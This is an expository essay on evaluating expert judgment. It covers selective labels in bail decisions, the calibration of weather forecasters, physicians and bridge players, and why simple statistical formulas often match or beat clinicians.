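Machine learning researchers study the funder's problem under the name "selective labels". A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for data in which human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Its example is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant will await trial in jail, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. In practice, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, the judge often sets a bail amount, and the defendant's release then depends on whether he pays it.

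D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions on very small loans. He could look up whether a borrower had repaid if loan officers had approved an application that the system would have refused, but if they had refused one that the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. He could therefore check the system only where it was stricter than the officers.

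Without further assumptions, the missing outcomes allow only a range of possible answers. Suppose a formula would also fund 200 of the 1,000 applicants, including 120 whom the funder chose. If 96 of those 120 succeeded, the formula would have between 96 and 176 successes, depending on how the other 80 would have done, for a hit rate between 48% and 88%. The funder's rate of 70% lies inside that range, so we can't tell which of them chose better.

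An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that rejected cases would have turned out like accepted cases with the same recorded facts, but this fails if the decision-maker noticed something that isn't in the record. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 who seem calm, and 6 of them fail to appear. He detains 40 who seem agitated, and 20 of them would have failed to appear. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for anyone with such a file, although the true rate for the whole group is 26%. It will recommend releasing all 100, and the judge will look needlessly harsh. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

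The judge's impressions might also be worthless, in which case the algorithm's estimate would be right. The released defendants' outcomes are consistent with both possibilities. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions. One common assumption is that each kind of case has some chance of release. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some offenders may be ineligible for bail, in which case there would be no similar released defendants to compare them with.

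That paper suggests using the experts' own knowledge to fill part of the gap. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this approach as treating a case as a bad risk when several decision-makers consistently reject it. This is reasonable for building a useful algorithm if the experts are already known to be good. But it can't validate the experts, because it assumes they are right whenever they agree. The workshops of Burgman and colleagues showed that agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

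### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. They studied defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict who would misbehave if released. Its predictions were actuarial, meaning made by a fixed rule, and used current charges, criminal record and age, but no other demographic facts.

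Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges should receive similar defendants over time. Because lenient judges release more of them, the researchers could observe outcomes for some defendants whom strict judges would have detained. They could start with the people lenient judges had released and have the algorithm choose the riskiest to detain, until its release rate fell to that of the strict judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction.

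An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison works. Out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. Strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The algorithm takes the 90 whom the lenient judges released and detains the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80. The algorithm and the strict judges have then each released 80 people, with 12 failures for the algorithm and 15 for the judges, and every outcome in the comparison is on record. It doesn't matter what the strict judges noticed about their defendants, because anything useful should have shown up as fewer failures.

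Chilton, in *Judges as Referees*, quotes the study's best-known estimates, which are that the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" is a loose label here, since the main outcome in the New York data was failure to appear in court.

The comparison between lenient and strict judges fails if courts steer easier cases to the lenient ones. Contraction also covers only the range between the two groups, because even the most lenient judges detain some people. In the example, the algorithm never had to decide about the 10 people whom the lenient judges detained, so its result is partly due to those judges. An algorithm that jails 41.9% fewer people must also release many whom the judges kept in jail. Nobody knows what those people would have done if released, so the researchers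 had to estimate it from released defendants with similar records. The headline figures are therefore less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

Judges may also care most about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both and reported that violent crime would fall too, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. They could not check every aim a judge might have.

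The economist Ashesh Rambachan later made a more cautious claim about New York judges. He estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate does not establish how well the others judge.

A simulated gain may also disappear when real judges receive the predictions. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. They found that the scores changed the sentences, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges kept showing leniency to young defendants, who are at high risk of reoffending. The judges may have predicted badly, or thought that young people deserve leniency whatever the risk.

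A randomised trial can settle some questions that contraction can't. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges without advice release 700, of whom 100 fail to appear, and judges with advice release 750, of whom 90 fail to appear. K, the number in each group who would fail to appear if released, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judges without advice detain 300 people, of whom K − 100 would have failed to appear, so they detain 400 − K people needlessly. By the same reasoning, the judges with advice detain 340 − K people needlessly, which is about 60 fewer whatever K is.

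The trial shows how much the advice improved the judges' decisions, even though nobody learns which detained defendants were harmless. This holds only if a defendant's behaviour depends solely on whether he is released, not on how the judge decided or what happens to other defendants. The trial doesn't show how good either group of judges is in absolute terms, because that depends on K. For an algorithm acting alone, it gives only a range, though a narrower one than contraction does.

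### What more data can cure

With 200 funded projects and a hit rate of 70%, the funder has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 20,000 projects, the margin would fall to about 0.6 points. She would know her hit rate very precisely but be no closer to knowing whether she has any skill, because larger samples reduce only random error, and most of the defects in a wicked environment are systematic.

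| Defect | Effect of more cases of the same kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases, or noisy outcomes | The error shrinks | More cases |
| No outcomes for rejected cases | None | Accepting some cases at random, or comparing lenient and strict decision-makers |
| The decision changes the outcome | None | Giving the same treatment to cases chosen at random |
| The population has changed | None, if the cases are old | Recent cases |
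| The judge relies on an irrelevant cue | May expose the mistake | Recording the cue and the outcome together, and comparing cases with and without the cue |

Random acceptance is the most general remedy, but its risks vary. A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and lose, at worst, the money it lends them. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so the bail researchers had to rely on existing differences between judges. Those differences don't help with defendants whom every judge detains, because the court never observes how they would have behaved if released, no matter how many cases it collects.

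## Are weather forecasters better calibrated than doctors, and why?

Unlike the funder and the bail judge, a weather forecaster sees the outcome of every forecast and can't influence it. If good feedback leads to good calibration, weather forecasters should be among the best-calibrated experts. Physicians are a useful comparison because they also judge uncertain events every working day but get much poorer feedback. The evidence suggests that forecasters are better calibrated, but their record also has flaws, and the two jobs differ in several ways besides feedback.

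### Rain in Montana and temperatures in Denver

The US National Weather Service has given the public numerical chances of precipitation since 1965. These forecasts have an unusually exact meaning, which is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at the official rain gauge (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). By 1984, when Winkler and Murphy published their review *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, researchers had evaluated very large sets of these forecasts in detail, which had not been done in any other field.

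*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes experiments with forecasters at work. In one, which ran from December 1972 to March 1973, nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle gave the chance of precipitation at several places for that day, that night and the next day. They gave one probability before they saw the Weather Service's computer-generated probability and another afterwards. The table compares the Great Falls forecasters' final probabilities, and the computer's, with what happened. It leaves out forecasts of 2%, 5% and 90%, which the forecasters rarely gave.

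| Stated chance | Forecasters: how often precipitation fell | Computer: how often precipitation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% of 398 forecasts | 1% of 261 |
| 10% | 2% of 952 | 5% of 603 |
| 20% | 10% of 526 | 9% of 699 |
| 30% | 23% of 271 | 22% of 364 |
| 40% | 25% of 149 | 37% of 233 |
| 50% | 49% of 172 | 44% of 106 |
| 60% | 41% of 110 | 48% of 23 |
| 70% | 48% of 21 | 0% of 2 |
| 80% | 44% of 16 | No forecasts |

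The forecasters could clearly tell when rain or snow was more likely, but they overestimated the chance at almost every level. Their average forecast was 20%, but precipitation fell in 12% of cases. Above 50%, a higher forecast no longer meant a higher risk. In the 147 forecasts of 60%, 70% or 80%, precipitation fell 42% of the time, somewhat less often than when they said 50%.

The 2,646 forecasts came from a single winter and only about 180 shifts, so many of them concerned the same storm or dry spell. The computer also forecast too much precipitation, 18% on average, so the winter may have been unexpectedly dry. Murphy and Winkler concluded that the stated chances were quite close to the observed frequencies in many cases and left considerable room for improvement in others. A few years later, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy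 and Winkler (1977) reviewed further results from the Weather Service's regular forecasts and from experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

In the temperature experiment, four experienced forecasters in Denver predicted daily highs and lows. Two chose the width of their own ranges. Each first chose a temperature they thought the true one was equally likely to fall above or below, then divided each half in the same way. This produced one range that should contain the true temperature 50% of the time and a wider one that should contain it 75% of the time. Over 132 forecasts, the true temperature fell inside the first range 45% of the time and inside the second 73% of the time, so these two forecasters were well calibrated.

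The other two estimated how likely ranges of a fixed width were to contain the true temperature. They gave 5-degree ranges an average chance of 60%, but only 46% of those ranges contained it. They gave 9-degree ranges an 80% chance, but only 66% contained it. All four worked in the same office and could check their forecasts against the same temperature records. With two people in each group, the gap between the groups might come from personal differences. It might also mean that people can be well calibrated when they answer a question in one form and overconfident when they answer it in another.

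### Physicians judging pneumonia

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981) examined physicians at an outpatient clinic who were treating patients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia. But they were sensitive to differences in how informative a symptom's presence or absence was, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly.

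They were therefore poorly calibrated, but they had some ability to discriminate. Suppose a physician gives a 60% chance of pneumonia to a group of patients of whom 20% have it, and a 15% chance to a group of whom 2% have it. Both estimates are much too high, but she has identified the group at greater risk. Anyone with enough of her past cases could use the repair that Foster and Hart describe to replace her 60% with 20% and her 15% with 2%.

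The physicians' decisions were consistent with the probabilities they gave. Christensen-Szalanski reported in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (1982) that physicians were more likely to diagnose pneumonia and order an X-ray when they considered pneumonia more probable. Most seemed to act as though a patient had pneumonia only when their estimate was above some cutoff. This is what a rational decision-maker would do. But the cutoff differed a lot between physicians, so two patients with the same estimated risk might receive different care.

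In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (1983), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that physicians misused informative normal findings when they treated patients with an acute cough. A normal finding is the absence of something that would suggest disease, such as a fever. They suggest that people may have trouble thinking about absent problems, and that patients talk mostly about what is wrong with them. If physicians gave normal findings too little weight, this could help explain why they overestimated the risk of pneumonia. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier result that they were sensitive to absent symptoms, though a physician might lower her estimate when a symptom is absent and still not lower it enough.

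### Other differences between the two jobs

Feedback is only one possible reason for the physicians' poorer calibration. Another is that pneumonia may be much rarer among patients with a cough than rain is among winter days. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that a sign appears in 80% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. The sign will appear in 24 patients with pneumonia and 97 without it, so a patient with the sign has only about a 20% chance of having pneumonia. A physician who forgot how rare the disease was could easily estimate the chance at 80%.

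The pneumonia study counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because the physicians seemed to use the base rate correctly. Weather forecasters can also overestimate an uncommon event. The Great Falls forecasters overestimated the chance of precipitation by about 8 percentage points in a winter when it fell in 12% of cases.

The physicians may also have given high numbers because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating someone who doesn't have it. This should affect whether a physician treats, not the probability she states. Let L be the harm from missing a case, C the harm from treating a healthy patient, and p the probability of disease. Treatment is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L). If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the cutoff is 10%. A physician can therefore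 honestly say that a patient probably doesn't have pneumonia but needs treatment anyway.

In practice, she may merge the two judgments and say "50%" when she means "this patient needs treatment". This doesn't necessarily harm her patients. If she doubles every probability but acts only above 20% instead of 10%, she treats the same people as a well-calibrated colleague would, so her results give her no reason to change. But patients can be harmed if someone else takes her numbers literally. For example, a colleague who applied the 10% cutoff to them would treat too many people. Differences in what physicians meant by the same number might help explain why Christensen-Szalanski found such varied cutoffs, though the physicians may simply have disagreed about the harms.

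Weather forecasters could have a similar motive, since people probably complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. But a gauge shows whether 0.01 inch fell, and the Weather Service can compare that result with the published probability. A physician who always gives high estimates faces no such routine check.

Forecasters in the 1970s also had probabilities from a computer, while a physician examining a patient with a cough probably had nothing comparable. Murphy and Winkler's experiment in Great Falls and Seattle tested how much this guidance helped. After seeing it, forecasters moved only about a fifth of the way, on average, from their own number towards the computer's, and their scores hardly changed. In Seattle they were right to be cautious. The computer's average probability of precipitation was 43% and the forecasters' was 35%, but precipitation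 fell in only 28% of cases. The computer gave a 100% chance of precipitation 21 times, and it fell on 12 of those occasions.

By Murphy and Winkler's scoring, the forecasters did better than the computer guidance in Seattle and slightly worse in Great Falls. The guidance therefore can't account for much of their skill in this experiment. But the forecasters looked at it only after examining all the other available information, and they might have relied on it more if they had seen it first.

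Forecasters also have more practice in stating probabilities. By the winter of the experiments, the Weather Service had been issuing numerical chances of precipitation for seven years. A physician may think "this could be pneumonia" and order an X-ray without putting a number on it. If the X-ray is clear, she learns that this patient doesn't have pneumonia, but not that her probability was too high, because she never stated one. Prompt feedback on her diagnoses may therefore do little to improve her calibration.

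The Denver experiment suggests that forecasters don't always need regular practice with a particular kind of question to be well calibrated on it. Public temperature forecasts carried no probabilities, yet the two forecasters who chose their own ranges did well after written instructions and some practice. The other two gave overconfident ranges, but less so than those in many other experiments. Murphy and Winkler attribute this to the forecasters' knowledge of the weather. However, all four already had experience with probabilities for rain, which may have helped.

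### Experts and amateurs at bridge

The psychologist Gideon Keren made a cleaner comparison in 1987, in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, because his experts and amateurs did the same task. A hand of bridge begins with an auction, in which one player, the declarer, commits to winning at least a certain number of rounds, called tricks. This commitment is the contract. The players then play their cards, and within minutes they all know whether the declarer has made the contract. Keren asked expert and amateur players to estimate beforehand how likely the declarer was to succeed.

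The experts were well calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. Neither the base rate of a disease nor a shortage of feedback can explain this difference, because both groups judged the same kind of event and soon learned the result.

Keren argued that feedback improves calibration only if the cases are related, so that people can learn about one case from the result of another. In many laboratory studies of calibration, people answer unrelated factual questions and say how sure they are. Someone who names the wrong capital of Brazil learns almost nothing about whether she knows the longest river in Europe. Bridge hands are related, so a player who fails because the opponents' cards were unevenly divided learns something about every later hand in which she needs an even division. Rainy days and patients with coughs are related in the same way, which suggests that physicians could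 become well calibrated if they recorded their estimates and saw the outcomes.

Keren's comparison shows that expert bridge players are better calibrated than amateurs, but it doesn't establish that experience made them so, because Keren could not assign people at random to become experts or amateurs. Experts have played more hands, but they may also have more talent for probability or more interest in reviewing their mistakes. Good calibration may even be a reason they became experts, because bridge rewards players who bid for a contract only when they are likely enough to make it. Players who constantly overestimate their chances will lose and may stop entering serious tournaments. An experiment that gave feedback to some players and withheld it from others would better test whether experience improves calibration.

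In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the amateur half of Keren's study at four tournaments in Warsaw. They collected 2,318 estimates from 190 players, who wrote them down privately after the auction. Declarers made only about 75% of the contracts that players considered certain or almost certain, and about 40% of those that players considered impossible or very unlikely. Like the physicians, the players showed some discrimination but poor calibration.

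These amateurs had played in a setting with quick, clear results and closely related cases, so such feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration. They may have had too little practice, or may not have compared the results with their expectations. Players have good reason to think about the chance of success, but Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that they rarely do so explicitly and never say the number aloud before play ends. This is also true of experts, so stating probabilities aloud can't be essential to learning them.

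The Warsaw study also tested whether people estimate badly because they have no reason to try. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players each received 100 zlotys, about €23, regardless of their estimates. At the other two, three players received between nothing and 200 zlotys depending on their Brier scores. Paying for accuracy made no difference. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that the cause is an intellectual limitation rather than a lack of effort, but they add that the payments may have been too small or the players already motivated. If there is such a limitation, Keren's experts show that some people can overcome it.

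Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The declarer wants to make the contract and the two defenders want to stop her, yet on average they gave very similar estimates. This is weaker evidence about whether fear of missing a case distorts physicians' estimates, because a physician may exaggerate to be safe, while a bridge player writing down a private estimate has nothing to gain by exaggerating it.

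### Differences within meteorology and medicine

Experts can be well calibrated on some tasks and not others, as with other kinds of expertise. In another of Murphy and Winkler's experiments, 14 forecasters in St. Louis estimated the chance of precipitation at each of five rain gauges and somewhere in the metropolitan area. If there is a 40% chance of rain at one gauge, the chance of rain somewhere in the area must be at least 40%, and it is usually higher because a shower can miss that gauge and fall on a suburb.

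The forecasters gave a higher probability for the whole area than for any single gauge in only 26 of 770 cases. In 685 cases, their figure for the area was the same as their highest figure for a single gauge, and in 59 it was lower, which is logically impossible. Murphy and Winkler concluded that the forecasters had misconceptions, most likely about the area probability. Forecasters were used to giving the average chance for a point in the area, and the official observation came from a single gauge, so their daily work gave them little opportunity to learn about the area probability. Murphy and Winkler also sent a questionnaire to almost 700 forecasters and found that many used their own definitions.

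Meteorologists' skill also varies with how far ahead they forecast. Wilks, of Cornell University, examined the long-range outlooks that the Weather Service's Climate Prediction Center issued between 1995 and 1998. These outlooks give probabilities for average conditions over a future period, so the forecasters wait much longer for each result and see far fewer results than someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain. The outlooks were biased, and sometimes overconfident or underconfident, but they contained information about which periods would differ from normal. Slow feedback may not explain these errors, because the atmosphere is also harder to predict that far ahead.

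Stewart and colleagues found that human forecasters predicted next-day temperature and precipitation very accurately and largely agreed with one another. The forecasters also did better than one of the computer models in operational use. Comparing temperature with precipitation showed how much accuracy depends on the task. These findings concern accuracy and not calibration alone, but they fit the idea that forecasters do best on predictable tasks they repeat every day.

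The predictability of a medical task may also vary from place to place. A 1991 study by Tape and colleagues examined physicians' judgments about pneumonia in three US states. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), it showed how important it is to examine this predictability along with the validity of the cues.

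## Why do simple formulas match or beat clinicians?

In Great Falls and Seattle, weather forecasters' probabilities were about as good as a computer's. Clinicians have done less well against formulas that a clerk could work out by hand. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning the same interviews, life histories and test scores into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them at a case conference. In the mechanical or actuarial method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them.

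### Meehl's comparison and later counts

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. According to Kahneman and Klein, the predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to patients' violence. The formulas used only some of the information available to the clinicians, but they were more accurate in almost every study. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which clinicians had done better, and another psychologist disputed that one, as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

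*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also found formulas somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the most stringent set of studies.

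Nearly half of the 136 comparisons were therefore draws. In a draw, the formula is the cheaper choice if it saves a clinician's time, but the result doesn't show that the clinician lacks skill. If a formula predicts well and a clinician does equally well on the same new cases, the study has validated both.

### Inconsistency and wrong weights

The lens model equation, which earlier helped to tell an unpredictable task from a poor judge, also shows how a formula gets ahead:

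r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

As before, r is the judge's accuracy (or achievement), Re is how well the cues predict the outcomes, Rs is her consistency, and G is how well her weights match the best ones. C is the correlation between what the cues leave unexplained in her judgments and what they leave unexplained in the outcomes. Rs is below 1 if she judges the same case differently on different days, or if she uses the cues in a way that no weighted sum can capture.

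Suppose we replace the judge with the weighted sum that best reproduces her judgments. This model applies her weights the same way every time, so its Rs is 1. The second term is then zero, and the model's achievement is G × Re. Psychologists call this replacement bootstrapping. It requires her judgments and the cues, but no outcomes. The table compares a judge (G = 0.9, Rs = 0.7, C = 0) with the model of her judgments and with a formula that has the best possible weights.

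| | Predictable task (Re = 0.8) | Unpredictable task (Re = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.504 | 0.189 |
| A consistent model of the judge | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| The best weighted sum of the cues | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Consistency raises her achievement by the same proportion in both tasks, but the gain is 0.216 in the predictable task and only 0.081 in the less predictable one. Her achievement cannot exceed Re, however consistent she is.

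A judge can still beat her own model if she knows something useful that isn't in the weighted sum, which would make C positive. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the equation to work out that the model wins if G × Re × (1 − Rs) is greater than the equation's second term. In the predictable task above, the judge would need a C of about 0.50 to match her model, compared with about 0.12 in the unpredictable task. Extra knowledge is therefore most likely to let the judge match or beat her model where the recorded cues predict least.

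### Goldberg's models of 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only a profile of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The criterion for accuracy was each patient's hospital or clinic diagnosis, either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed that the profile had to be interpreted as a whole, so adding up separate scores should work badly.

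| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scores | 0.46 |
| A formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

The models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated in 86% of comparisons. Testing a model on the same patients used to build it could give it an unfair advantage, so Goldberg also built models from some of the patients and tested them on the rest. Models built from half the patients were still more accurate in 86% of comparisons, and models built from only a tenth of the patients (about 86 people) were more accurate in 72%.

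Kahneman and Klein say that the only plausible explanation is that human judgments are noisy enough to lose much of their validity. Noise does explain why a model could beat the clinician it was based on, but in this study it accounts for little of the clinicians' overall shortfall. Replacing a typical clinician with a consistent model that kept the clinician's weights raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31. Using the best weights instead raised it to 0.46, but finding those weights required the diagnoses.

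The criterion also had a weakness. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient samples as uncontaminated, presumably because the diagnosticians there had not relied on the same questionnaire. The typical model beat the typical clinician in two of those three, but in the largest, with 181 patients, the clinician was ahead by 0.20 to 0.13. The result is therefore firmer for all 861 patients than for those whose diagnoses were independent of the test.

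Other studies suggest that the effect is general. A 2007 working paper version of *Determinants of linear judgment* covered 259 task environments. People's average achievement was 0.55, while consistent models of the same people would have averaged 0.64. The average Re was 0.79, so better weights would again have added more than consistency. These figures come from the lens model equation rather than from tests on new cases, so they probably overstate the accuracy of the models and formulas somewhat.

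In the working paper, bootstrapping helped more when the environment was predictable, when judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and when researchers gave them ready-made cues. Experts were more consistent than novices after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, but their overall achievement was no higher.

### Crude weights

If a judge's model does well because it captures her expertise, her weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by building 10,000 models with random weights for each of several prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. In both cases they first put the cues on a common scale, because adding a raw test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades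 almost irrelevant. Dawes calls these models "improper" because their weights are not chosen to fit the outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's task) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
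| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, and equal weights did better than both. The judges mainly contributed by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. These results undermine the idea that bootstrapping recovers a subtle policy that the expert applies unreliably.

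Weights matter so little because two sums of the same cues usually rank cases in much the same way. Suppose two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and measured on a common scale. If one person counts X twice as much as Y, and another counts Y twice as much as X, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades often are, the correlation between the totals is higher.

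A sum can even approximate a rule that isn't a sum. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had calculated the values by multiplying pairs of these features. After practice with the right answers, participants' estimates correlated 0.84 on average with the true values. An equally weighted sum of the three features correlated 0.97.

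Fitted weights did best on Goldberg's task but not on the others, and the number of cases helps explain why. When there are few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns that won't recur. Dawes advises at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. Goldberg's task had 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients per score. The Illinois data had only 90 students and 10 cues, or 9 students per cue.

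Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The correlation of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee rests on only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The measure of success was the opinion of other faculty members. The researchers could test the committee's ratings only on students it had admitted, and it had admitted them partly because it rated them highly. Those ratings therefore covered a narrow range, which makes their correlation with later success smaller than it would be among all applicants.

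### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave a famous example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we have just heard that he broke his leg. It would be unreasonable to stick with 90%. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the cases used to build it.

The example shows that a clinician should sometimes overrule a formula, but not how often. When a formula and a clinician give opposite yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right, so overruling the formula helps only if the clinician is right in more than half of those cases. Suppose a formula is right about 700 of 1,000 patients. A clinician who overrules it for 20 patients, and is right about 18 of them, raises the total to 716. If she sees exceptions too often, overrules it for 200 patients and is right about 80,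 the total falls to 660. In both situations she can point to patients the formula would have misjudged, so such patients don't show that overruling it helped overall.

Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor gave up Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better overall. He recommends that clinicians write down their predictions in advance, so that they can recall their failures as easily as their successes. These records would also show whether clinicians are right when they override a formula, provided someone later finds out what happened to the patients.

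In the early studies, clinicians usually had more information than the formulas and were still less accurate, which suggests that the extra information rarely justified departing from the formula, or that clinicians overlooked the cases where it did. But the studies measured average accuracy, and noticing a decisive fact in one case out of a thousand hardly changes a correlation, even if it saves a life. The studies therefore don't show that a clinician should follow a formula when she learns, say, that a patient has just stopped taking a vital medicine.

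### Fair comparisons and changing conditions

Defenders of clinicians also point out that a formula depends on experts to supply its cues. Dawes agrees, and thinks supplying cues is what experts do best. He describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors could recognise relevant features that an untrained person would have missed, but they couldn't combine them into a rating that predicted survival.

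The comparisons may have been unfair to clinicians, who in practice also find cues themselves by meeting patients and deciding what to ask them. Goldberg's psychologists saw only a row of scores. The working paper version of *Determinants of linear judgment* gives this complaint some support. In tasks with more than three cues, people's average achievement was 0.62 when they had to work out the cues themselves and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a study that supplies all the cues may leave out the part of the job people do best.

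Others have objected that researchers picked poor judges. Dawes replies that even the best judges rarely beat the formulas. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 44.4 firms correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities would alone have classified 48 correctly, and only nine officers beat it. Dawes chose this ratio after the outcomes were available, which may make it look more accurate than it is.

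Libby's study was also the only published exception to bootstrapping that Dawes knew of, because the officers did slightly better than models of themselves. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers. Whether a person or a model does better therefore depends partly on how skilfully the researcher builds the model.

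Most studies used outcomes that are known fairly soon, such as grades or diagnoses, so clinicians might still do better at predicting a patient's life over twenty years. Dawes concedes that the results could differ, but sees no reason why they should, since the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. He adds that critics had had 25 years to produce a counterexample. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that clinicians do better over long periods, but it doesn't establish that they do worse, because hardly anyone had run the comparison.

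Finally, a formula can go out of date. The personnel manager whose local university had lowered its standards would get bad advice from a formula based on its earlier graduates. A person might hear about the change and adjust at once, while a formula stays the same until someone refits it. But the manager hadn't noticed the change, and both she and whoever maintains the formula need recent outcomes to discover the problem. Equal weights give some protection because they still work reasonably well when one cue becomes more important and another less so, but they fail if a cue that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one.

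### What is left when there is no criterion

All these comparisons between clinicians and formulas required a criterion, an outcome against which to check the predictions. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on decision-making, says that recruiters and parole judges get little or no prompt feedback on their choices. But a researcher who finds the outcomes in existing records can still use them to fit a formula that beats the experts. The New York bail study relied on court records in this way.

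Nobody can fit a formula without records of similar cases with known outcomes. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a formula with 11 cues needs between 165 and 220 such cases. An evaluator needs much the same records to prove an expert's skill, so fitted formulas are hardest to build in the fields where we would most like an alternative to unproven experts. Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students for their eventual professional achievement. Even if everyone agreed on how to measure this, the results would not be available until at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates.

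Some simpler mechanical aids don't require outcomes.

| Aid | What it needs | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| A model of one judge | That judge's ratings of perhaps a hundred cases, with the cues recorded | The judge's wrong weights |
| The average of several judges | Separate ratings of each case by several people | Mistakes that most of them share |
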